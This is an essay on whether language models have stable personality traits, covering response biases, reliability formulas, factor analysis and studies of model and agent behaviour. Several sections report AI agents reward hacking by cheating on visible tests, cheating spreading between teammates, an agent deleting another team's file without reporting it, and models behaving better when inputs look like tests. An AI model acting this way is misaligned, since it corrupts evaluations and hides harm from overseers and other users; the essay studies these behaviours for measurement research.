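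Psychologists usually take it as a good sign when answers to a scale's items correlate with one another after reverse-keyed items are flipped. Meyer and colleagues checked this on 29 scales and tasks, most of them about risk-taking. In models, the average correlation between items depended almost entirely on the proportion of reverse-keyed items (*r* = −0.95 across the 29), while in people the relationship was much weaker (*r* = −0.41). When nearly all the items were forward-keyed, the models' Cronbach's alpha, a common index of reliability with a maximum of 1, reached 0.85 to 0.96. When the items were balanced, the correlations fell to about zero and alpha could turn negative. A high reliability figure for a language model may therefore result from an imbalance between forward- and reverse-keyed items.

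Someone can get the profile they want by choosing the items. The gap between a forward-only score and a reverse-only score is twice the bias, which is why the model in the example could score either 4.2 or 2.2. Meyer and colleagues computed both profiles for all 56 models and found larger gaps than in the average person, including for leading models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. The gaps were larger on risk than on personality, which is a problem for using such tests to judge safety. The comparison with the average person is a little unfair, though, because averaging over many people cancels out their individual biases. The figure of 9–16% is a better guide because it comes from differences between individual people.

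Training that rewards models for pleasing users should make them lean towards agreement, so it doesn't explain why the biases went in both directions. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put questions about legal texts to five models and found that in English they leaned towards "no". Four of the five did so even when asked whether they disagreed, so that "no" meant agreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". Because the direction varies between models, no single correction will work for all of them.

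### What balanced items leave in the score

Balanced items cancel a preference for high numbers but not a preference for answers that sound good. A model that describes itself flatteringly will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", which counts as low neuroticism. So even the trait estimate can contain a habit of answering. Balancing also doesn't ensure that scores predict behaviour. Contreras (2026) reverse-worded about half of the items in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* and still found that the scores barely tracked behaviour.

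Careful balancing can still recover answers that depend on content. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave twenty moral dilemmas to ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, some of them at several levels of reasoning effort. Huang varied whether the question was about approving or opposing, which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B. Every model had at least one bias. With step-by-step reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of 0.70 (the maximum is 1) towards the word "no". GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no preference for either word, but it favoured the affirmative verdict under any label, with a pull of 0.42, a bias that reversing the question would not have revealed.

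Huang then asked the models to state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the replies. In a typical model, these decisions correlated at 0.87 with numerical ratings of the same dilemmas, so the answers clearly depended on what the dilemmas said. The correlation is weaker evidence of individual character, because it is across dilemmas within one model, and the models mostly ranked the dilemmas in a similar order. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, with a different ranking that persisted when the form of the question changed.

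### Seventy-five million word ratings

Wulff, one of the authors with Meyer, has also found differences between models that a general response bias can't explain. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten downloadable models rate words on 14 scales, such as how concrete, funny or masculine a word is. The vocabulary came to more than 100,000 words. The models rated each word five times at a temperature of 1, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. Kriegmair and Wulff split each rating into parts:

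*y*ᵢⱼₖ = *μ* + *τ*ᵢ + *β*ⱼ + *ι*ᵢⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼₖ

Model *j* gave word *i* the rating *y* on repetition *k*. The overall average is *μ*, *τ* is the part of the rating that models share for the word, *β* is the model's tendency to rate everything high or low, *ι* is the part specific to that model and that word, and *ε* is noise. Suppose models rate "lawyer" 4.5 on average, on a scale from 1 (very feminine) to 7 (very masculine), and one model's ratings across all words average 0.3 above the overall average. Its expected rating for "lawyer" is 4.8, so if its five ratings of the word average 5.6, *ι* is about 0.8.

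This model-by-word part made up 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for gender. Agreement between the models made up 32.1%, and general offsets and noise made up the rest. In simulated data with no model-by-word differences, the same analysis never attributed more than 0.033% of the variance to them.

The deviations were also related across scales. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted a model's deviations on one scale from its deviations on the other thirteen, and then tried again with other models' deviations as the predictors. The model's own deviations explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance, depending on the model. (These are ratios, so they don't show how accurate the predictions were. Explaining 3% instead of 1% would also be a threefold improvement.)

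This is good evidence of individuality, because neither noise nor a tendency to give high numbers would produce it. But it doesn't yet show traits, because the deviations might be related only through differences in how the models understand some words. A model that takes "bat" to mean the animal will give it different ratings for touch, humour and excitement from one that takes it to mean sports equipment. The ratings would then predict one another across scales even if the models didn't differ in character.

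The method could also miss a real trait. The models rated both how positive and how negative each word is, but the morality scale had no such counterpart, so a model that saw moral significance in everything would get the same *β* there as one that tended to choose high numbers. Other traits might show up in *ι*. A timid model, for instance, might rate words for dangerous things as unusually alarming and rate other words normally. To test this, researchers would have to choose the words in advance and then check whether the models that rated them as more alarming also acted more cautiously. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the deviations persist when words appear in context, and whether they predict behaviour at all.

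### Being recognisable and having a character

Differences between models are even easier to find in ordinary prose. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The classifier then identified the source of new answers with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Identifying one of five equally likely sources takes 2.3 bits, and this accuracy implies that an answer supplies at least 2 bits. The "yelding" label in the earlier example supplied only 0.12 bits for each new case.

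Most of that information is about wording and layout. The classifier was still 88.9% accurate on answers with the punctuation removed and the words shuffled, and 73.1% accurate when given only formatting such as headings and bullet points. ChatGPT's answers often contained "certainly" and "such as", and Claude's often contained "according to" and "based on". Such habits are also easy to copy. When Sun and colleagues trained two different base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

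Kriegmair and Wulff compare these regularities to response styles. That seems right for most of the signal, but not all. Accuracy was still 58.1% after another model had condensed each answer into a one-paragraph summary, so the models also differed in what they wrote about or how much detail they gave. Giving brief answers is a real behavioural tendency, and someone could reasonably call it a minor trait, but it doesn't show whether the model is honest or careful.

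Recognition has since become easier for some models. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For eight other developers, it was right for at most 35% of texts, and it usually mistook Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude. The mistake suggests that Kimi K3's prose resembles Claude's, but it is no reason to expect Kimi K3 to refuse the same requests.

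In *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, Żatuchin (2026) reports a classifier that identified, with 97.8% accuracy, which of five AI services had written a single answer. It still did well when the questions moved to a different subject, but profiles of how the services recommended brands did not carry over. When people asked for gift ideas, one service named 8.41 brands per answer and another named 0.94. On questions about which brands lead a product category, the first named 3.01 and the second 3.91. The change of subject may not fully explain this reversal, because Żatuchin collected the two sets of answers differently. Even so, "names a lot of brands" would have been a poor description of the first service, although its style was recognisable in both sets.

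## Consistency across prompts and situations

A tendency that disappears when the question's topic changes is hard to call a trait. Human tendencies often disappear in a similar way, and psychologists have argued since the 1960s about what this implies.

### The person-situation debate

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed studies that observed the same people in different situations, and found that correlations between their behavior in one situation and another were rarely much above 0.3. Some of the evidence went back to the 1920s, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. The average correlation between scores on different honesty tests was only about 0.23. A child who copied answers in class was not much more likely than other children to cheat at a game.

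Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act measures a trait about as badly as a single exam question measures a pupil's knowledge of history. He had students record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. One day's records usually agreed poorly with another's, but averages over many days agreed closely.

The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists had long used to work out how many questions a test needs, explains the difference. Suppose that scores in each situation have a variance of 1 and that any two situations correlate at *r*. Then a share *r* of the variance is common to all the situations, and the rest, 1 − *r*, is specific to each one. Averaging over *k* situations keeps the common part and divides the specific part by *k*, so the reliability of the average is

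*r*ₖ = *r* / [*r* + (1 − *r*) / *k*] = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

If *r* is 0.2, an average over five situations has a reliability of 0.56, and an average over twenty has a reliability of 4 / 4.8, or 0.83. The average over twenty should therefore have a correlation of about 0.83 with an average over twenty other situations of the same sort.

People can therefore differ reliably in how they behave overall even when correlations between single situations are low. But their behaviour in any one situation remains hard to predict. The correlation between the twenty-situation average and behaviour in one new situation is √(0.2 × 0.83), or 0.41. Observing more situations cannot raise it above √0.2, or 0.45, which would still leave 80% of the variance in the new situation unexplained. This may matter less to a company that runs a model a million times and cares mostly about the average than to someone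 who asks it one question about a contract.

The formula also counts anything the measurements share as part of the trait. This could be a respondent's preference for high numbers, if twenty questionnaire items are all keyed in the same direction, or something peculiar to refund disputes, if all twenty measurements come from them. Mischel and Philip Peake made a similar point against Epstein in 1982. Averaging over many days can show that a student is reliably punctual for lectures, but not that the same student hands in essays on time.

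### If-then profiles and distributions of states

Mischel still thought that people have personalities, and with Yuichi Shoda he proposed describing a person by an if-then profile, a list of situations with the person's typical behaviour in each. In their best-known data, observers at a summer camp recorded how aggressively children reacted in five kinds of situation, such as teasing by another child or a warning from an adult. Two children could have the same average aggression across situations and still differ in a lasting way, because one reacted aggressively to adults' warnings and the other to approaches from other children.

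William Fleeson described traits by the spread of a person's behaviour as well as its average. He asked people to report, several times a day, how they were behaving at that moment. Each person's reports covered a wide range, so someone who was quiet on average was sometimes very outgoing, but the centre of the range differed reliably from person to person. In Whole Trait Theory, which grew out of this work, a trait is the whole distribution of momentary states, together with the goals and beliefs that produce the variation.

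Both accounts allow behaviour to vary a great deal, as long as it varies systematically. Suppose an evaluator measures how often two models give in to a user who disputes a correct answer. The user either claims to be a doctor or gives no reason, and the evaluator tries two equivalent wordings.

| | User claims to be a doctor | User gives no reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, first wording | 80% | 20% |
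| Model A, second wording | 78% | 22% |
| Model B, first wording | 80% | 20% |
| Model B, second wording | 20% | 80% |

On average, both models give in to the user half the time, and both vary widely. Model A's variation depends on the user's claimed expertise, so an evaluator can expect the same pattern with a third wording. The evaluator has no such basis for predicting how Model B will respond.

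Predictable variation is not quite enough, though. Grok 3 predictably chose whichever option came first, but this was still a response bias. The "if" in a profile has to be a feature that bears on what the behaviour means. Spelling mistakes are a borderline case because they do not change what a user is asking but might suggest that the user is a child, and a model could reasonably answer a child differently.

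Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, write the general idea as

*Y* = *τ* + *s*(*X*) + *ε*

where *Y* is the behaviour, *τ* is the individual's stable level, *s*(*X*) is the response to situation *X* and *ε* is noise. Model A's pattern belongs in *s*, and Model B's reversals belong in *ε*. If *s* is the same for every model, it describes the situations and not the models. An if-then profile tells us something about an individual only if *s* differs between individuals, and Harry and Feng add a separate term to their full model for this reason.

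### Reordering a questionnaire

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, by Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, is the largest study of irrelevant variation. They gave 25 downloadable models a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 27-item one on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. They put the questions in 250 random orders and also tried 100 paraphrases of each. Most of the tests ran at temperature zero. Larger models gave steadier answers, but even models with more than 400 billion weights had standard deviations above 0.3 for a single question, on a scale from 1 to 5.

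Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. A standard deviation of 0.3 is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, because a model that gives its usual answer in nine runs out of ten and moves by one point in the tenth would produce it. Whether that much variation matters also depends on how much the models differ from each other, as with repeatability in animals.

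The order of the questions affected the answers because the researchers asked them one after another in a single conversation. Reordering them changed the text before each question, including the model's own earlier answers. If each question had started a new conversation, order could not have made a difference at a temperature of zero. The experiment therefore measured how far earlier answers influence later ones. This influence can also make answers steadier. When the researchers paraphrased the questions, keeping the earlier conversation made the four models with more than 50 billion weights steadier, but it made the 19 smaller ones much less steady.

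Step-by-step reasoning made answers more variable. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model produces different justifications in different runs, and that these lead to different answers. They ran this comparison at a temperature of 0.6, where each token of reasoning is another random draw, so some of the increase may come simply from having more draws. They also replaced questionnaire items that only make sense for humans, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example, but answers to the new questionnaires were about as unstable as answers to the old ones.

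### The same prompt in four conversations

In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) prompted an agent to be high or low in one Big Five trait and had it talk to a second agent with no assigned personality. The agents talked in four settings: small talk, a dispute with a seller over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a burning museum, and a conversation with someone who needed comfort.

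The results depended on the measure. Another language model, which knew the setting, rated each conversation for the five traits. Its ratings separated high-trait from low-trait agents most clearly in the small talk and the museum task, and less clearly in the dispute and the comforting. Counts of words hardly changed between settings. Agents with the high-agreeableness prompt scored between 10.3 and 10.4 for positive-emotion words in all four settings, and agents with the low-agreeableness prompt scored 4.6 or 4.7. The agreeable agents used these words at about the same rate in an angry dispute as in a friendly chat, whereas most people would vary more.

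Han and colleagues suggest that the variation in the ratings may be a human-like adjustment to context, as Whole Trait Theory would predict. A simpler possible explanation is that distress calls for sympathy from everybody, so even an agent with a disagreeable prompt may sound kind, and the difference between the agents shrinks. In the notation above, this would be an *s* that all the agents share. To show that an agent has a profile, the researchers would need to find that it departs from the shared response in the same way in new disputes with new wording.

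The prompts also named the behaviour that the researchers then measured. One described the agent as "energetic, sociable, talkative, and enthusiastic". If that agent talks a lot, it has followed an instruction, and its behaviour is consistent across settings partly because the prompt stays the same.

### Simulated people who vary too little

Harry and Feng found a far more extreme case of this rigidity. Their real data were Big Five trait scores for posts by 1,667 Reddit users, with three posts per user, each from a different forum. Differences between users accounted for about 1% of the variation in scores. When Claude Haiku 4.5 played these users from written descriptions, differences between the simulated users accounted for 91% of the variation, or 80% when the prompt also mentioned the forum. The share fell to 28.5% when the prompt instead gave the model an identity chosen to suit both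 the person and the forum, with no fixed trait.

The 1% probably understates how consistent the real users are, since a single post about bicycle repair may contain very little evidence of extraversion. With the exact average of 0.013 as *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of only 0.21 even for twenty posts per user, far below what Epstein found with daily records. But measurement noise would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap between 1% and 91%.

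In another test, the same kind of simulated person was very sensitive to wording. Harry and Feng tried to reproduce a published survey of 829 Black adults in the United States, in which people's reactions to an advertisement for a clinical trial depended on how much they trusted the healthcare system. Simulated people with a fixed description matched the direction of five of the six published effects. After Harry and Feng added one neutral sentence that named the theme of the advertisement, the simulated people matched none. Six directions make a coarse test, since guessing would match three on average, but the result is still a warning that a prompted role can look almost perfectly consistent across forums and yet change its answers because of an incidental sentence.

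### Cheating after a teammate has cheated

Sometimes the situation matters so much that an average is nearly useless. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check, with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Vaid told the agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33% of agents cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, but 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

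A single cheating rate for these agents would depend mostly on how often the evaluator let them see a cheat. "Cheats after seeing a teammate get away with it" is much more informative, and it doesn't require the agents to cheat at a similar rate everywhere. An ascription can therefore be informative even if the behavior varies across situations, as long as it specifies those situations. The behavior must still be robust to irrelevant wording, because otherwise nobody could say which situations to specify. To distinguish the six models from one another, the pattern would also have to be stronger in some than in others.

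The most awkward condition for an evaluator is whether the input looks like a test. A model that behaves better when it does has a valid if-then profile, but the evaluator sees only one side of it. Averaging over more tests does not help, because they all share the feature that causes the better behaviour. Tosato and colleagues accept that models may recognise a test and change their answers, but argue that steadiness over hundreds of random question orders would be harder to fake than a good average. That may be so, but a questionnaire is recognisable in any order. Comparing test results with records of ordinary use would be a better check.

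### Weights, assistant, role or conversation

Whether variation counts against a trait also depends on what is supposed to have the trait. The pseudonymous writer janus argued in *Simulators* (2022) that a pretrained model is best understood as a simulator that can produce a vast range of characters. In a related account, Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023) described a chatbot's output as a kind of role play. On either account, the same weights can produce a patient physician and a Shakespearean villain without inconsistency, much as one actor can play both parts.

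Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, argue that this picture underrates the helpful assistant, because post-training makes it a privileged character that recurs without anyone asking for it. They ask which of several entities, if any, to count as a mind. Most of their candidates could also have traits, and someone can ascribe a trait to one of them without taking a view on whether it is a mind.

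The weights are the least promising candidate for having ordinary character traits. Beckmann and Butlin report that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects treating the model as an individual partly because its behaviour differs so wildly between contexts. When Tosato and colleagues prompted models to play an antisocial character, scores on desirable traits fell and scores on undesirable ones rose. This is evidence that the prompted role is disagreeable and evidence against calling the weights agreeable, but it does not count against calling the default assistant agreeable, because the model was not playing that assistant. A particular chip would be no better a candidate than the weights, since one chip can process many conversations at once and one conversation can move between data centres.

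The models stayed in their default assistant role when the questions were reordered, so any change in their answers does count against the assistant's consistency. It isn't evidence of inconsistency within a single conversation, where the questions come in only one order.

A model can develop lasting tendencies within a single conversation. Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty team record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Seeing a cheat does not alter the weights, so the difference must come from the text that the agents carried over from the first task. "This agent cheats" may be a good forecast for as long as the agent keeps that text, but it is of little use for predicting how a new agent with the same weights and no such history will behave.

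A model's behavior can also change partway through a conversation. A long discussion of the model's own experience can move it away from the assistant persona until it says it is conscious, and researchers can follow this shift in its internal activations. If the traits belong to the conversation, then the conversation's traits have changed. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to Phineas Gage, the railway worker who became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod went through his brain, but whom most people regard as the same man. If the traits belong to the persona, the assistant kept its traits and another character replaced it.

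Ascribing personality to a persona makes inconsistency easy to explain away. If every rude reply by definition comes from another persona, then "the assistant is polite" can never be false, and it predicts nothing. Testing the ascription requires a way to identify the assistant that does not depend on the behaviour in question. One way is to specify the circumstances, such as a new conversation with no system prompt. Another is to look for the persona inside the model. Beckmann and Butlin use this kind of evidence to argue that the assistant is a real unit.

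The weights can still have a different sort of trait, one that describes how behaviour changes with the text. For example, earlier conversation tends to easily disrupt the behaviour of the smaller models that Tosato and colleagues tested. But describing a model this way may add little for someone who already knows its size.

### Two models called Gemini

In everyday speech, people often ascribe a trait to a brand, which can cover many different sets of weights. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate is 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Someone told that "Gemini cheats" or "Gemini rarely cheats"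 therefore can't predict much without knowing which Gemini is meant. Knowing the version number helps a great deal, since the Gemini 4 models all scored between 8.0% and 19.5%.

A company's name is sometimes more useful than this. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest cheating rates. But Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%, so a description of "Claude" can become outdated after one release.

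It is less clear that 25 scenarios are enough to show a general tendency to cheat. Faisal reports that they are spread over 11 environments. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it. Faisal also reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The repetitions reduce the noise within a scenario but add no new situations. If cheating rates in any two scenarios correlated at 0.2 across models, the Spearman-Brown formula would give the 25-scenario average a reliability of 0.86. If scenarios in the same environment were so alike that only the 11 environments counted, the reliability would be 0.73. Either would be good enough to tell Neon from Flash, but not to rank models whose scores are close. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

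Gemini 3.8 Flash's average cheating rate of 62.8% means that it cheated at least once in 16 or more of the 25 scenarios, since no scenario can contribute a rate above 100%. This is good evidence that its tendency to cheat is not confined to one kind of task. Neon's 8.0% is more ambiguous. It could come from occasional cheating in every scenario, or from cheating every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23. An operator could deal with the second pattern by keeping Neon away from two kinds of task, but the first would require checking its work everywhere. In a team whose members can see one another's work, either pattern might change as soon as one teammate's cheat is accepted.

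## Whether behaviours vary together

An operator who has seen an agent ask before deleting files may want to know whether it will also double-check a payment. If agents that do one tend to do the other, the label "cautious" covers both, and testing for the first behaviour helps predict the second. If the two behaviours are unrelated, they need to be tested and labelled separately.

### Behavioural syndromes in animals

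Biologists call a set of correlated behaviours a behavioural syndrome. *Behavioral syndromes* (Sih, Bell and Johnson, 2004) gives the example of species in which some individuals are more aggressive than others across a range of situations. In the best-documented syndrome, according to *Effect of diet on the structure of animal personality*, individuals that are more aggressive towards their own species are also bolder towards predators.

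A syndrome describes a particular population at a particular time, because correlations between behaviours can appear or disappear within a species. Smith and Blumstein (2012) cite work on fishing spiders in which adults were consistently bold or shy across several contexts but juveniles were not. *Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches* reports no significant correlations among five behaviours in subadult or mature birds. Among young adults, however, the more aggressive birds were less bold (*r* = −0.57), the reverse of the usual pattern. *Among-year variation in the repeatability, within- and between-individual, and phenotypic correlations* covers eight years in a wild population. Aggression and risk-taking had an average correlation of 0.32, but some pairs of behaviours were negatively correlated in some years.

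Two behaviours can also rise together within one individual. If hunger makes a bird both bolder and more aggressive, its boldness and aggression will be correlated from day to day, even if all the birds are equally bold on average. Biologists use the word "syndrome" only when individuals' averages for the two behaviours are correlated.

### Factor analysis with four behaviours

Dozens of behaviours produce hundreds of correlations, which researchers summarise using factor analysis. The analysis starts from a table with a row for each individual and a column for each behaviour. The invented figures below are the percentages of test cases in which each of eight models showed each of four behaviours.

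| Model | Asks before deleting a file | Checks a payment twice | Praises a weak poem | Gives in to pushback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| E | 40 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| F | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| G | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| H | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The first two behaviours have a correlation of 0.8, and so do the last two. Every other pair has a correlation of 0. The common factor model explains such a pattern by a smaller number of hidden dimensions:

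**R** = **ΛΛ**ᵀ + **Ψ**

**R** is the table of correlations between behaviours. **Λ** has a row for each behaviour and a column for each factor. Its entries, called loadings, are the correlations between behaviours and factors if the factors are uncorrelated with each other. To get an entry of **ΛΛ**ᵀ, one multiplies two behaviours' loadings on each factor and adds up the products. **Ψ** contains the share of each behaviour's variance that the factors do not explain.

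Two factors fit the example exactly. Asking and checking each have a loading of 0.89 on the first factor and 0 on the second, and praising and giving in have the opposite pattern. Multiplying 0.89 by 0.89 gives the correlation of 0.8, and the factors leave 0.2 of each behaviour's variance unexplained. Two behaviours per factor are too few to determine their loadings separately, so this solution sets them equal. An analyst might name the factors "caution" and "flattery", but the names are an interpretation. The axes can also be rotated without changing the fit, and analysts usually rotate them until each behaviour loads mainly on one factor.

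To choose the number of factors, researchers look at the eigenvalues of **R**, which measure how much variance each dimension accounts for, in units of one behaviour's variance. Here they are 1.8, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.2. In parallel analysis, researchers generate many tables of random numbers of the same size and keep a dimension only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all the corresponding random ones. Random tables for eight models and four behaviours typically have a largest eigenvalue of about 2, so researchers would keep neither factor. If 80 models had shown the same correlations, the largest random eigenvalue would be about 1.3, and they would keep both.

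Researchers compare factors from two samples with Tucker's congruence coefficient:

*φ* = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / √(Σ *a*ᵢ² Σ *b*ᵢ²)

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the loadings of behaviour *i* in the two samples. By convention, 0.95 or more means that the factors are the same, and 0.85 to 0.94 that they are similar. If a second sample gave loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 on the caution factor, *φ* would be 0.97. The coefficient ignores overall strength, so a factor with all its loadings cut in half would score a perfect 1.

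### The Big Five in language models

People's answers to Big Five questionnaires produce five factors, each with its own block of items. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, looked for the same blocks in answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each model answered a 60-item questionnaire as 100 different personas, and no model reproduced the human pattern.

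In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) ran a six-dimension questionnaire about 400 times on each of three GPT models, at randomly chosen temperatures. One model gave the same answer to some items in every run, which made factor analysis impossible. In the other two, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items. A response bias could produce this factor by pushing all the reverse-scored answers in the same direction.

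Both experiments analysed one model at a time, so they reveal little about how models differ from one another. Peereboom and colleagues did the equivalent of testing one bird 400 times. They acknowledge that this design cannot recover a trait structure if a model is more like an individual than a population.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *Personality Without Persons?*, using 244 models from 49 families. They adapted the items to make sense for language models, but differences between models still accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five dimensions merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. At 0.92, two dimensions share 85% of their variance, so a second label from the merged group adds very little information to the first.

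A single tendency to give the approved answer could explain the merger. Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with versions given alignment training, which is meant to make a model helpful and harmless, and found that the training moved scores towards socially desirable traits. If the training had a stronger effect on some models than on others, scores on all the desirable traits would rise and fall together across models.

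The problem may lie with the items written for humans. Contreras used items written for language models and found five clear factors across 25 models, although the scores were only weakly related to the models' behaviour.

### 27,803 records of agents at work

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked for factors in what agents do. They collected 345,667 public records from 21 benchmarks, covering 12 kinds of task such as software engineering, web browsing and dialogue. Each record contains the steps an agent took and the text it wrote. The researchers removed records that were too short to analyse or came from models outside their target group, such as versions fine-tuned for one task. They then kept at most 30 records for each combination of model, task and harness (the program that connects a model to its tools), which left 27,803 records from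 80 models and 50 harnesses.

Zhao and colleagues described each record with 318 features. For 211 of these, another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the moves in each step as planning, reasoning, executing and so on. They then calculated how often each kind of move occurred, at what stage, and what followed it. The other 107 features came from LIWC-22, a program that sorts words into categories such as pronouns and positive emotion. After subtracting the average effects of task and harness, they ran three tests on the features.

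| What the test checks | Requirement | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| Stability within a task | Averages from two random halves of the runs correlate at 0.7 or more, after a correction for halving the data | 179 |
| Consistency across tasks | Differences between models in one task correlate with those in another at 0.3 or more, on average | 118 |
| Differences between models | Models account for at least 10% of the remaining variance | 79 |

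Mischel gave the 0.3 figure for people. The last requirement, a minimum repeatability of 0.10, is lenient compared with the animal average of 0.37. Three-quarters of the features failed at least one requirement, so most of what the researchers measured was not trait-like even by these standards.

Factor analysis of the 31 surviving features about actions gave two factors, which explained 78% of their variance. A separate analysis of the 48 language features gave four, which explained 71%.

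| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | Correlation with release date |
|---|---|---|
| Planful | Says what it will do next at almost every step | 0.42 |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just observed before acting | −0.24 |
| Talkative | Writes in full sentences instead of terse notes | −0.36 |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | −0.68 |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with cheerful interjections | −0.53 |
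| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "not", "never" and "always" | −0.06 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were among the most planful models, and GPT-5.1 was the least planful. Zhao and colleagues repeated the procedure 12 times, leaving out one kind of task each time, to check that no single kind had produced the factors. The two action factors reappeared every time, with a congruence of at least 0.97. The absolutist factor's congruence fell to 0.61 without the software engineering tasks, and the factor had no counterpart without the dialogue tasks.

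Claude Opus 4.5 appears to be listed under two names, so the results contain an accidental retest. The two entries differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations on five factors, which is less than the typical gap between two models picked at random. On the absolutist factor they differ by 3.0, so we can learn little about the model from that score.

The factors had almost no relation to self-reported Big Five scores. The correlation was 0.07 between energetic and extraversion, 0.12 between planful and conscientiousness, and −0.20 between responsible and agreeableness. The last is in the wrong direction but small enough to be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues report that matched traits and behaviour usually correlate at about 0.30 in people. They interpret the result as a gap between models' self-reports and their behaviour, but it may partly reflect how little the questionnaires measure. If models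 barely differ in their Big Five scores, as Zierahn and colleagues found, most of the variation in those scores is noise, so the scores can't correlate strongly with any behaviour.

### Trait or writing style?

The four language factors look mostly like writing style. "Talkative" is a misleading name for a factor that measures the form of sentences, not how much a model writes. A model scores high on "responsible" by writing "please" and "we", and nobody has shown that such a model takes more care with other people's files. Beekman and Jordan objected to the same kind of relabelling when biologists called a measured distance "boldness". The style is consistent across tasks, so it can help predict how a model's next report will read. But Sun and colleagues found that a model can pick up another's style through training on its conversations, so style is a poor basis for predicting conduct.

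Planful and deliberate are better candidates because they concern the order in which an agent does things. Planful scores also had a correlation of 0.38 with success on the tasks. Even so, part of the covariation behind these factors is arithmetic. An agent that states a plan at almost every step will have a high share of planning early, midway and late in the run, and planning will tend to follow whatever else it does. The analysis counts all of these as separate features, and they all load on the planful factor. Several versions of one measurement will correlate with each other even if the agent has no broader tendency. (The word counts overlap too, since the "function words" category includes the articles and auxiliary verbs that LIWC-22 also counts separately.)

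The labels behind the action factors are also unreliable. When a person labelled 56 of the same steps, agreement with GPT-OSS-120B was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-OSS-120B labelled 22 of the steps as containing planning, while the person labelled 11. If GPT-OSS-120B wrongly labels certain phrases as planning, a model that often uses those phrases will seem to plan more than it does.

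The records may also be missing some plans. Nearly all of OpenAI's models scored below average on the planful factor, and OpenAI does not release the full reasoning of its proprietary reasoning models. An agent built on one of them could plan carefully in text that the public records don't include. Hidden text is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI's two downloadable GPT-OSS models, whose reasoning is visible to anyone who runs them, also scored well below average. "States its plans" is therefore a safer description than "planful". To justify "planful", researchers would need evidence that does not depend on the agent's commentary, such as whether it gathers the files it needs before it starts editing.

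### Size, release date and family

Behaviours can also vary together because some models are more capable than others. An agent is more likely to ask before deleting a file if it notices that another team is using it, and more likely to query a payment if it notices that the invoice is a duplicate. An agent that did both would look cautious, although it might just be more attentive to detail.

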